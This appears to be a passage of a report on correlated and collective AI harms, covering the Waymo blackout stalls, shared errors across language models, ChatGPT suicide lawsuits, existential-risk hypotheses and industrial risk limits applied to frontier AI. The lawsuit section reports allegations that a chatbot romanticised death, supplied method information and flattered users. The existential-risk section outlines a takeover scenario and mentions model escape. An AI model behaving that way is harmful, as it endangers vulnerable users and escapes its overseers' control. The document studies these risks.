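A California regulator was looking into the stalls within three days, according to Republic World's *California Examines Incidents of Stalled Waymo Robotaxis After San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). The utilities commission questioned Waymo on 9 January. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company's representative described a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed first responders. Waymo at first treated the number of stops as confidential but released it three weeks later.

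Since 1 July 2026, a state law passed before the blackout has required operators to connect first responders to a human within 30 seconds. SFMTA also wanted companies to have emergency plans and test them in exercises with the city, under requirements that increase with fleet size. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

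Later events support these proposals, which address the fleet. On 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to see the fireworks, Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock, and a remedy for dark traffic signals was of little use in the crowd. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that the manual overrides meant for public safety staff reportedly hadn't worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). He asked for proof that driverless systems can handle large-scale incidents.

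In November, Waymo paused its service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Within a week it announced another pause, this time before the storms arrived (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). Pausing early reduces the cars' exposure to flooding without the need to predict which streets will flood, but it also leaves people without a ride in bad weather.

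California's ban on Waymo cars on freeways, in force since 11 November, followed different failures. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state imposed it after cars repeatedly drove into construction zones and one tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. A regulator can find faults like these by observing individual cars.

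### Safer per mile

Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers do. The figures Waymo published on 24 September 2026 cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

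The last row amounts to about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% rarer.

This comparison is observational, so trips were not randomly assigned to robots and humans. Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that federal regulators require. The human rates come from police records and mileage data for the same areas. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. The human rate for any injury is also corrected for the 32% of such crashes that are never reported to the police, many of which involve minor injuries. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, still nearly four times Waymo's.

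The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it compares Waymo with existing traffic, not with a sober driver in a new car. It also doesn't adjust for the time of day. Waymo did the analysis itself, but used peer-reviewed methods and public data that others can check. A twentyfold gap in serious crashes is probably too large for these weaknesses to explain.

But the blackout hardly shows up in this record, which counts crashes and not delays such as a stopped car holding up an ambulance. Even if the record included such harm, a failure of many cars at once would have to lead to about 55 serious injuries to cancel the benefit so far. That is a strong argument against taking the cars off the road, but a weaker one for skipping emergency planning, since a large fleet blocking evacuation routes after an earthquake could plausibly cause that many serious injuries in a day.

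### The arithmetic of failing together

A fleet can have a low average number of failures and still have very bad days. Take n cars, each of which fails on a given day with probability p. On its own, each car contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of failures, a measure of how widely that number swings around its average. There are also n(n − 1) ordered pairs of cars, and each adds r × p(1 − p), where r is the correlation between two cars' failures. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the two cars always fail together. The total is

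variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r].

With 1,000 cars and p = 0.01, the average is ten failures a day whatever the correlation. If r = 0, the variance is 9.9, so the standard deviation, its square root, is about 3, and nearly every day has between four and sixteen failures. If r = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 32. This small correlation has a large effect because it applies between each car and all 999 others.

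When failures are correlated, a bigger fleet barely reduces the relative variation in how many cars fail. With a correlation of r = 0.1, the standard deviation stays at about 315% of the average as the fleet grows from 1,000 cars to 100,000, whereas with independent failures it falls from 31% to 3%. This is why insurers dislike correlated losses.

The formula is also limited because very different fleets can have the same average and correlation. In one fleet, about 109 of the 1,000 cars fail on one day in eleven and none fail on the other days. In another, about nine cars fail on an ordinary day, but all 1,000 fail on one day in a thousand. Both fleets average ten failures a day, with a correlation of 0.1. A city could live with the first fleet, but the second would occasionally paralyse it. A regulator could distinguish between them by using a limit on societal risk.

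Past data may not reveal which kind of fleet a city has. The second fleet has about a one-in-three chance of going three years without a day when many cars fail at once, and until that day its failures look independent. An analyst would have to look for shared causes directly, by asking what all the cars depend on.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Many people and companies rely on a few language models, so, as with the robotaxis, one fault could affect many of them at once. Using models from different makers helps only if those models make different mistakes.

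Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with answers from hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models that both got a question wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

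Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, about 20% got none. Some were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so shared error accounts for only part of the gap.

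*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. The comparison is a little unfair to voting because weaker models also had a vote. Still, if 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would almost always be right.

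*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) expresses the loss as an effective number of independent forecasters, which follows from the variance formula:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

Forecast errors had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten copies of one model were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using ten different models raised this to only about 2.2.

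Measured correlations between models' errors can exaggerate the risk that the models will fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Part of this correlation arises because the measure subtracts the actual outcome from each forecast, so when something surprising happens, all reasonable forecasters are wrong in the same direction. Some of the models may also have seen answers in their training data.

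Bad questions can have the same effect. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer, and traced such agreement to flaws in the test. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one expected and on which models and questions one includes, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the reason two models are both wrong matters little to a user who relies on one to catch the other's mistakes.

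### What diversity would and wouldn't cure

Using several suppliers protects best against failures that start with one of them. If three companies with separate software and separate remote staff had run San Francisco's robotaxis, a backlog at one wouldn't have delayed the others' cars. Similarly, a hospital with a second chatbot from another maker could keep working after a faulty update to the first.

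Using several suppliers gives much less protection against causes that affect all of them. All three taxi companies would have faced the same dark traffic signals, and if each had adopted the same cautious rule, all three might have run short of staff at once. Language models trained on much the same text can repeat the same misconception, even if different companies sell them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate a system's real diversity, and recommends measuring how the models behave and checking the result against actual failures.

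Diversity also has drawbacks. Having three suppliers instead of one makes it less likely that everything fails together, but it usually makes a failure somewhere more likely, and each system needs its own testing. San Francisco expects several more driverless car companies, and its dispatchers could have to wait on hold with more than one of them.

A fallback that needs no shared resource is more useful when the same cause affects every supplier. A robotaxi that can't get an answer within a minute could pull out of traffic by itself, provided it can find a free space while hundreds of others are looking for one too.

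## Chatbots and suicide: many separate harms without a single disaster

Hundreds of robotaxis failed together in the San Francisco blackout, and the city attributed no death to them. By contrast, families in the United States and Lebanon say in lawsuits that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT encouraged a relative to die by suicide. Each case involved private conversations, and the cases were often months apart. If the families are right, one product contributed to all these deaths, but there was no single day when anyone could have declared an emergency.

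### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) puts weekly users at the time at more than 800 million, so the estimate amounts to about 1.2 million people a week. About 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 wouldn't give yearly totals, because the same person may appear in more than one week.

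These figures measure distress, not harm that ChatGPT caused. Someone may be planning suicide before opening the program, and the conversation may make things better, worse or no different. Any product with 800 million users will have many in distress.

The estimate is also rough, because a system that catches most of the real cases will raise false alarms too. Suppose, with invented figures, that 0.1% of users are at risk, that the system catches 90% of them, and that it wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, made up of 720,000 real cases and 480,000 false alarms, and would miss another 80,000 people at risk.

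To find out how many suicides ChatGPT causes or prevents, researchers would have to compare similar people who used different versions of it, or none. OpenAI could do this when it gives an update to some users before others, if it could also learn what happened to both groups. Even a very large trial might miss a modest effect. If ten people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, a group of a million users would have about 100 suicides in a year. A version that raised the risk by 20% would lead to about 120 in another group of a million, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

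OpenAI's tests measure what the model writes, not what happens to the user. The company estimated that its October 2025 update cut undesirable responses about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, the new version behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77%. The clinicians who rated responses agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so even experts partly disagree about what counts as a good answer. OpenAI did not give the starting rate of undesirable responses in real use. If 1% of the 1.2 million people had been getting a bad response each week, a 65% cut would have lowered that number from 12,000 to 4,200.

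### Raine v. OpenAI and the later suits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and deepened his hopelessness. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their argument that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material.

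OpenAI responded the same day with *Helping people when they need it most*, which conceded that the company's filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and that it was still working to make its safeguards reliable in long conversations. A week later, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported, the company announced a 120-day plan to strengthen protections for teenagers, let users name trusted contacts, and pass conversations that showed acute distress to a model that applies safety rules more consistently. OpenAI later added summaries that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next.

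More families sued, and in February 2026 a California court brought twelve cases together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The lawyers' motion discussed eight of them, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The number of coordinated suits had reached 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that a federal case over a man who killed his mother and then himself is going ahead separately because the judge refused to pause it.

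One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* quotes his father, who says ChatGPT made Mathias believe a character like his was bound to suffer. The suit alleges that the chatbot romanticised death and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he wrote about suicide. He died six months after the October update. A single death can't show whether the update lowered the overall rate, but if the allegations are true, the update didn't fix some serious failures.

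### How liability works for one victim

A lawsuit like the Raines' concerns a named person, so the court can examine the conversations, ask what the company knew, and consider whether a different response would have prevented the death. If the family wins, it receives compensation, and the company has a reason to change the product. OpenAI began making changes long before any judgment, so the threat of liability, together with the publicity, may already have had some effect.

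The family also has to show that the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI had been testing its models for responses to suicide and self-harm, so it had foreseen this type of event. It is harder to establish what the company should have recognised about one user. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is more plausible when a user hides a plan than when a teenager writes openly about suicide for weeks.

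The families and OpenAI also disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can argue that its design was defective without proving that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI says it is a service, which would require the families to prove negligence, a harder task. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the cases as an application of traditional product liability to a new technology. The dispute was still unresolved in December 2026.

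Proving causation is probably the biggest obstacle, because suicide usually has several causes. Conversation records help, since they may show that the chatbot discouraged someone from talking to a parent. Few earlier products kept such a detailed record of their interactions with the person they allegedly harmed.

### What changes at the scale of hundreds of millions

Civil courts normally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose that a design choice raises the number of suicides among users from 1,000 to 1,200 a year. It has killed 200 people, but the totals don't identify them. For any one of the 1,200 families, the chance that the design made the difference is

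200/1,200 = 1/6.

If statistics were the only evidence, every family would lose. Records of the conversations would let families win where the chatbot's influence is visible, but not where a slightly more flattering tone made a lonely person a little lonelier. Many families would never sue, for the reasons Smuha gives, such as not knowing that an AI system was involved. Liability can therefore leave a company paying for much less harm than it causes.

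Lawsuits also leave out the people the chatbot helps. If the same design prevented 300 other suicides, the total would fall to 900, although 200 families would still have lost someone because of the chatbot. A court is right to ignore the 300 when it decides whether a family was wronged, just as a surgeon's successes don't excuse a careless operation. But a regulator deciding whether to withdraw the chatbot would have to count those 300 people too.

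State governments can avoid some of these problems. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. A state can try to prove this from what the company said and what it knew about the dangers, without establishing what caused a particular death. The states also object to features that affect every user, such as the models' excessive agreement (sycophancy) and imitation of human emotion. However, nine state courts may now reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

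### Is the total a collective disaster?

Separate deaths, however many, aren't a collective disaster, but these deaths may have a shared cause. *Case Update*, published by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, traces the first coordinated cases to one model, GPT-4o, and notes that the court found common questions of law and fact. That finding is a reason to handle the cases together, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4o caused the deaths.

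Even if the deaths were proven to share a cause, they wouldn't happen together. If a flawed design added one in a million to each user's yearly risk of death, it would cause about 800 deaths a year among 800 million users. These would be spread out at about 15 a week, without clustering in any city. A law that counts only the deaths in a single incident would miss all 800.

The alleged harms have also not overwhelmed society's ability to respond. Courts, doctors and crisis lines are still working, and the deaths have come slowly enough to give OpenAI time to change its product between them. These deaths are therefore not a collective disaster in the sense used for the corrupted chatbot update. Under the OECD's definitions, each death that ChatGPT helped to cause would still be a serious AI incident.

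The same product could cause a disaster if its failures happened at the same time, as they would after such an update. Even a safeguard could overload crisis lines. ChatGPT directs people in distress to these lines, and if 5% of the 1.2 million people flagged in a week called one, that would be 60,000 calls. If OpenAI lowered its threshold for referrals overnight, the extra calls could all begin on the same day, much as the robotaxis' requests reached Waymo's remote staff all at once. It would be sensible for OpenAI to warn the crisis lines first.

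### Could smaller harms add up to a collapse?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that many smaller harms from AI could together lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. Under this accumulative hypothesis, the harms could wear down society's resilience until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. The usual picture of existential risk is instead a single decisive event, in which a superintelligent system pursues the wrong goal, gains control of computing, factories and energy, and becomes harder to stop with each gain.

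Under this hypothesis, different AI systems first do local damage, which spreads through the links between parts of society. The harms then amplify each other, and society becomes less able to correct itself. Finally, a shock arrives that a healthier society would have survived. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, unemployment and violations of rights have already weakened institutions. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

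A simple model with invented numbers shows why the loss of self-correction matters so much. Let D be the damage to society's institutions, from 0 (intact) to 100 (no capacity left), and suppose that

yearly repair = D × (100 − D)/400.

Repair is slow when there is little damage to repair or when few working institutions remain to do it. If AI adds 5 points of damage a year, D settles at about 28, where repair keeps pace with new damage. A sudden shock would then have to add about 45 points to push society past the level from which it can recover. If AI adds 6 points a year, D settles at 40, and a shock of just over 20 points is enough. Raising the yearly damage by a fifth therefore more than halves the shock that society can survive. Above 6.25 points a year, repair can never keep up, and society collapses even without a shock.

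The chatbot suicides fit only the first step of the hypothesis. They are grave local harms, but a death in one family doesn't obviously weaken a power grid or a bank, or make the next death harder to prevent. So far they have prompted more repair, through lawsuits, product changes and state action. The hypothesis is more plausible for damage to public trust, because people who distrust courts and newspapers will also distrust their corrections.

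Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can spread worldwide, but poor evidence for irreversible collapse, since societies recovered. The 2040 scenario has a similar weakness. Its final shock, an attack that blacks out three continents, would be a disaster even for a society in good condition, so the scenario doesn't show how much the earlier harms contributed.

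Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and that better monitoring is needed, but accepts that researchers still have to identify the critical thresholds and simulate the process. Until they do, the accumulative hypothesis is a reason to look for links between harms but can't be used to estimate the probability of collapse.

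For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development, with international monitoring similar to that for nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, the paper proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics think that talk of catastrophe takes attention away from people whom AI is already harming. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". To a bereaved parent, a debate about superintelligence could easily look like a way for companies to change the subject.

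*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about existential risk, others read headlines about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe but didn't consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

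In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was the only sign of distraction, and it fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third experiment, with 4,800 people, those who read about existential risk rated the impact 0.11 points higher. The margin of error allows for a drop of at most about 0.2 points, so a distraction effect of 0.42 points is unlikely.

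These experiments measured people's opinions shortly after they read a few headlines, not how governments spend money or companies assign their safety staff, where the competition would do the most damage. An engineer who spends a month improving the isolation of models in training can't spend that month improving the detection of suicidal users. Even if the critics are wrong about public concern, they could still be right about a particular budget.

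Public campaigns may benefit from attention to present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues more broadly that concern about one danger seldom comes at the expense of another. The state lawsuits, for example, cite both the harm to children and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Iowa has added a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents.

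The two kinds of harm also mostly need different safeguards. Lawsuits, age checks and better responses to distress can prevent some individual suicides, and a company can learn from each case before the next. If a model might escape and do irreversible damage, its developer must isolate it effectively before training starts, because compensation would come too late and the company might be unable to pay it.

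## Dangerous industrial plants: limits on individual risk and on societal risk

A chemical plant can kill its neighbours one at a time in small accidents over many years, or hundreds of them in a single accident. British and Dutch regulators therefore measure both individual risk, which is the risk to each neighbour, and societal risk, which is the risk of accidents that kill many people together. Some researchers want AI developers to adopt similar limits on both kinds of risk.

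### The British limits

*Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains how the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, decides which risks a company may impose. HSE sorts risks into three bands. A risk in the top band is unacceptable whatever its benefits, and one in the bottom band is broadly acceptable. A risk in the middle band is tolerable if the company has made it as low as reasonably practicable. For members of the public, the top band is above a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year and the bottom band is below 1 in a million. Workers may face up to 1 in 1,000. HSE puts the background risk of death at about 1 in 100 per year, averaged over a lifetime.

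HSE admits that the upper limits on individual risk "rarely bite", because most industries keep risks well below them. But an activity can cause public alarm even if it is safe for each person. HSE gives the example of a railway disaster, after which the political response may show that people find the total risk unacceptable, even if the risk to each passenger is small. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for major industrial sites, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

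This figure came from a political decision about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where several hazardous installations stood near people's homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that, after improvements, it was just tolerable. HSE based its criterion on that level of risk. It warns that the figure may not suit other disasters, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, and that its criteria are guidelines to apply with common sense. In June 2025 HSE was moving the framework to web pages and said it did not intend to change the principles.

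A regulator needs both limits because a plant can meet either one and still break the other. A plant with only one neighbour and a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of killing that person will never cause a mass disaster, but the neighbour's risk is ten times the British limit for the public. A plant that threatens a whole town at once may still expose each resident to very little risk.

In practice, Britain has enforced its criterion for large accidents less strictly than the word "intolerable" suggests. HSE's now-withdrawn guidance for major-accident sites, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, told inspectors that it was not policy to enforce improvements when the only problem was societal risk. Companies were to make the cheaper improvements voluntarily and leave larger ones until they replaced old equipment.

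### How an F-N curve works

The 50-death criterion covers only one size of accident, while an F-N curve covers every size. It plots F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N. To draw one, an analyst lists the accidents that could happen at a site and estimates how often each would occur and how many people it would kill. For each N, the analyst then adds up the frequencies of the accidents that kill at least N people to get F. If one type of accident kills 20 people once in 10,000 years and another kills 200 once in a million years, F is 101 in a million a year at N = 20 and 1 in a million a year at N = 200.

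A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph, often of the form

F = C/N^a.

C is the frequency allowed for accidents that kill at least one person, and a sets how fast the allowed frequency falls as the death toll rises. Accidents that kill ten times as many people may happen a tenth as often if a = 1, and a hundredth as often if a = 2. On logarithmic scales both limits are straight lines, and the one for a = 2 is twice as steep.

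HSE's published criterion gives only one point on the line, a frequency of 1 in 5,000 per year for accidents that kill 50 or more people, and doesn't specify a slope. The withdrawn guidance assumed a = 1. With that slope, the British line would be F = 0.01/N, since 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01.

### The Dutch rules

The Dutch limit on individual risk is much stricter. According to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for local authorities, no home or large office may stand where a person's chance of being killed by an accident with dangerous substances is more than 1 in a million per year. The calculation assumes that the person is outdoors and unprotected day and night, so the real risk to residents is lower.

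The Netherlands has a guideline for risk to groups, which authorities may exceed if they can justify it. *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale omgevingsvergunningen voor milieubelastende activiteiten* (2023), the permit policy of Zuid-Holland, the province around Rotterdam, gives the guideline as 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill ten or more people, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more. These values follow F = 0.001/N², where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people and N is at least ten.

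| Deaths in one accident | British line, if a = 1 | Dutch guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |

In the British column, only the figure for 50 deaths is official. The Dutch figure for 50 deaths is calculated from the formula. Risk above the British line is intolerable, and a company below it must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The Dutch guideline is a reference value that prompts closer review. If a plant exceeds it, Zuid-Holland asks for a new calculation that includes further safety measures and uses the design with the lowest group risk, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

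The Dutch government has moved away from the curve. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving reports that an evaluation found it poorly matched how officials and citizens think about danger. Under the planning law in force since January 2024, the main tool is a map of "attention areas", where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Municipalities can use it to keep hospitals out of these areas or to require stronger buildings. *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a factsheet from the fire service's centre for major hazards, explains that the law no longer prescribes the curve, though authorities must still consider the chance of an accident that kills ten or more people.

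An attention area depends mainly on the hazard, with probability used only as a cut-off. The 2020 plan left out accidents expected less than once in a billion years, and officials were still discussing whether to set the cut-off at once in 100 million. The map therefore doesn't distinguish a fire expected every thousand years from one expected every million years. Zuid-Holland, which is densely populated and heavily industrial, has kept calculating group risk, partly because this shows which accidents contribute most to it. The group-risk curve is probably better than the map for deciding which valve to replace first, but the map is probably better for deciding where to build a school.

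### Two plants with the same individual risk

Imagine two plants with 1,000 neighbours each. Plant A has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an accident that kills one neighbour at random. Plant B has a 1 in a million chance per year of an accident that kills all of them. The yearly risk to each neighbour is

Plant A: 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a million
Plant B: 1/1,000,000 × 1 = 1 in a million.

Both plants therefore just meet the Dutch individual limit, and both have an expected 0.001 deaths a year. Plant A's F-N curve is 1 in 1,000 at N = 1 and zero after that, while plant B's is 1 in a million from N = 1 to N = 1,000. The values of F on each curve add up to 0.001, because summing F over every N from 1 upwards always gives the expected number of deaths a year.

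The limit F = 0.001/N² allows a frequency of 1 in 1,000 at N = 1, so plant A just passes. (The actual Dutch guideline doesn't assess plant A, because its accidents never kill ten people.) At N = 1,000 the limit allows 1 in a billion, which plant B exceeds a thousandfold. Plant B could comply by making the accident a thousand times rarer, or by reducing exposure so that the accident, at its present frequency, would kill at most 31 people.

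The British line allows 1 in 100 at N = 1 and 1 in 100,000 at N = 1,000, so each plant passes with the same tenfold margin. With a = 1, a plant gets no extra penalty for concentrating the same expected deaths in one accident. Setting a above 1 adds this penalty, and whether it is morally justified is a separate question.

HSE can also consider large accidents when it decides how much a company must spend on safety. The withdrawn guidance valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion that a company should spend up to ten times the benefit. Eliminating the danger at either plant for 30 years would prevent 0.03 expected deaths, a benefit of about £50,000, so the company might have to spend up to £500,000. This calculation again treats the two plants alike, but HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes a principle that judgments about cost should reflect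 "large numbers of people being killed in one go", which would justify asking more of plant B. HSE's advice wasn't entirely consistent, because in the withdrawn guidance it preferred expected deaths as a measure, after researchers had questioned formulas that give large accidents extra weight.

### What the limits would reveal about a chatbot

The two imaginary medical chatbots from the first section resemble the two plants. Each injures an average of 1,000 of its hundred million users a year, but the second does so through a corrupted update that injures 50,000 about once in fifty years. If one in a hundred of the injured dies, the yearly risk of death is 1 in 10 million per user for both chatbots, well inside HSE's broadly acceptable band.

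Only the second chatbot would fail the British criterion for large accidents. It kills 500 people about once in fifty years, a hundred times the frequency that HSE would call intolerable at a chemical site, while the first never kills 50 people at once. HSE didn't design its criterion for software, so the comparison has no legal force. But it shows how a product could look safe to every user and still fail a test that chemical companies have faced for decades.

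### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

AI developers have mostly set capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated probability and severity of harm, like those for chemical plants. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argued that developers should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds in day-to-day decisions.

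The proposal has three steps. A regulator or company first sets a limit on acceptable risk. Analysts then build a risk model that traces how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm. Finally, they use the model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back below the limit.

An example with invented figures shows how this might work. Suppose a regulator allows an AI model to add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills 1,000 or more people. Suppose also that a group able to attempt such an attack appears once every five years and always tries to use the model. Then

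added risk per year = 0.2 × P(safeguards fail) × (increase in the group's chance of success).

Without safeguards, the model can be allowed to raise the group's chance of success by at most half a percentage point. That level of ability becomes the capability threshold. If safeguards stop 95% of such groups, the model can be allowed to raise the chance by up to ten percentage points. Beyond that, the developer needs better safeguards.

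The main advantage of starting from risk is consistency. A company that sets its thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons separately may unknowingly accept far more danger in one area than in the other. Koessler and colleagues add that choosing the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

Choosing the limit is difficult, and other industries have not agreed on a figure. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the frequency considered unacceptable for accidents that kill 1,000 people was 1 in 10,000 a year for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, but 1 in a billion a year for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. They think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to choose the limit for AI, although companies now make this decision implicitly each time they release a model.

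The total risk a limit allows also depends on what the limit covers. American regulators used to allow rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. If an AI regulator gave each company its own allowance, the total risk allowed would grow with the number of companies. HSE's criterion for a single chemical site has the same weakness, but chemical sites are usually far apart, while one attacker can use models from different developers.

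### What risk modelling has achieved since

Later work has produced better methods but few usable numbers. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) adapt established engineering tools to AI. One is the fault tree, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They also recommend structured ways of collecting experts' estimates, and calculations that account for failures with a shared cause.

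Touzet and colleagues found existing practice fragmented. Published scenarios tend to cover one kind of danger, such as cyberattacks, and usually leave out part of the path from hazard to harm. Most published estimates measure only what a model can do. A capability score is an input to a risk model, just as the amount of chlorine in a tank is an input to an F-N curve. It doesn't measure how many people would misuse the capability or how well their targets could defend themselves. Touzet and colleagues say that the link between test scores and real-world harm, which the biological example assumed, still needs research.

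How to tie acceptance criteria to actual harm was still an open question in April 2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists it as one, while noting that recent proposals combine capability thresholds with numerical levels of risk and detailed scenarios.

They also criticise developers' common shortcut of measuring only the risk a new model adds over a baseline. If the baseline is the company's previous model or a competitor's, the total risk can rise unnoticed. For example, if each release increased the risk by an invented 5%, each step would look small, but the risk would more than double after 15 releases. A fixed limit on the total would prevent this.

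### Acting on a hazard without a probability

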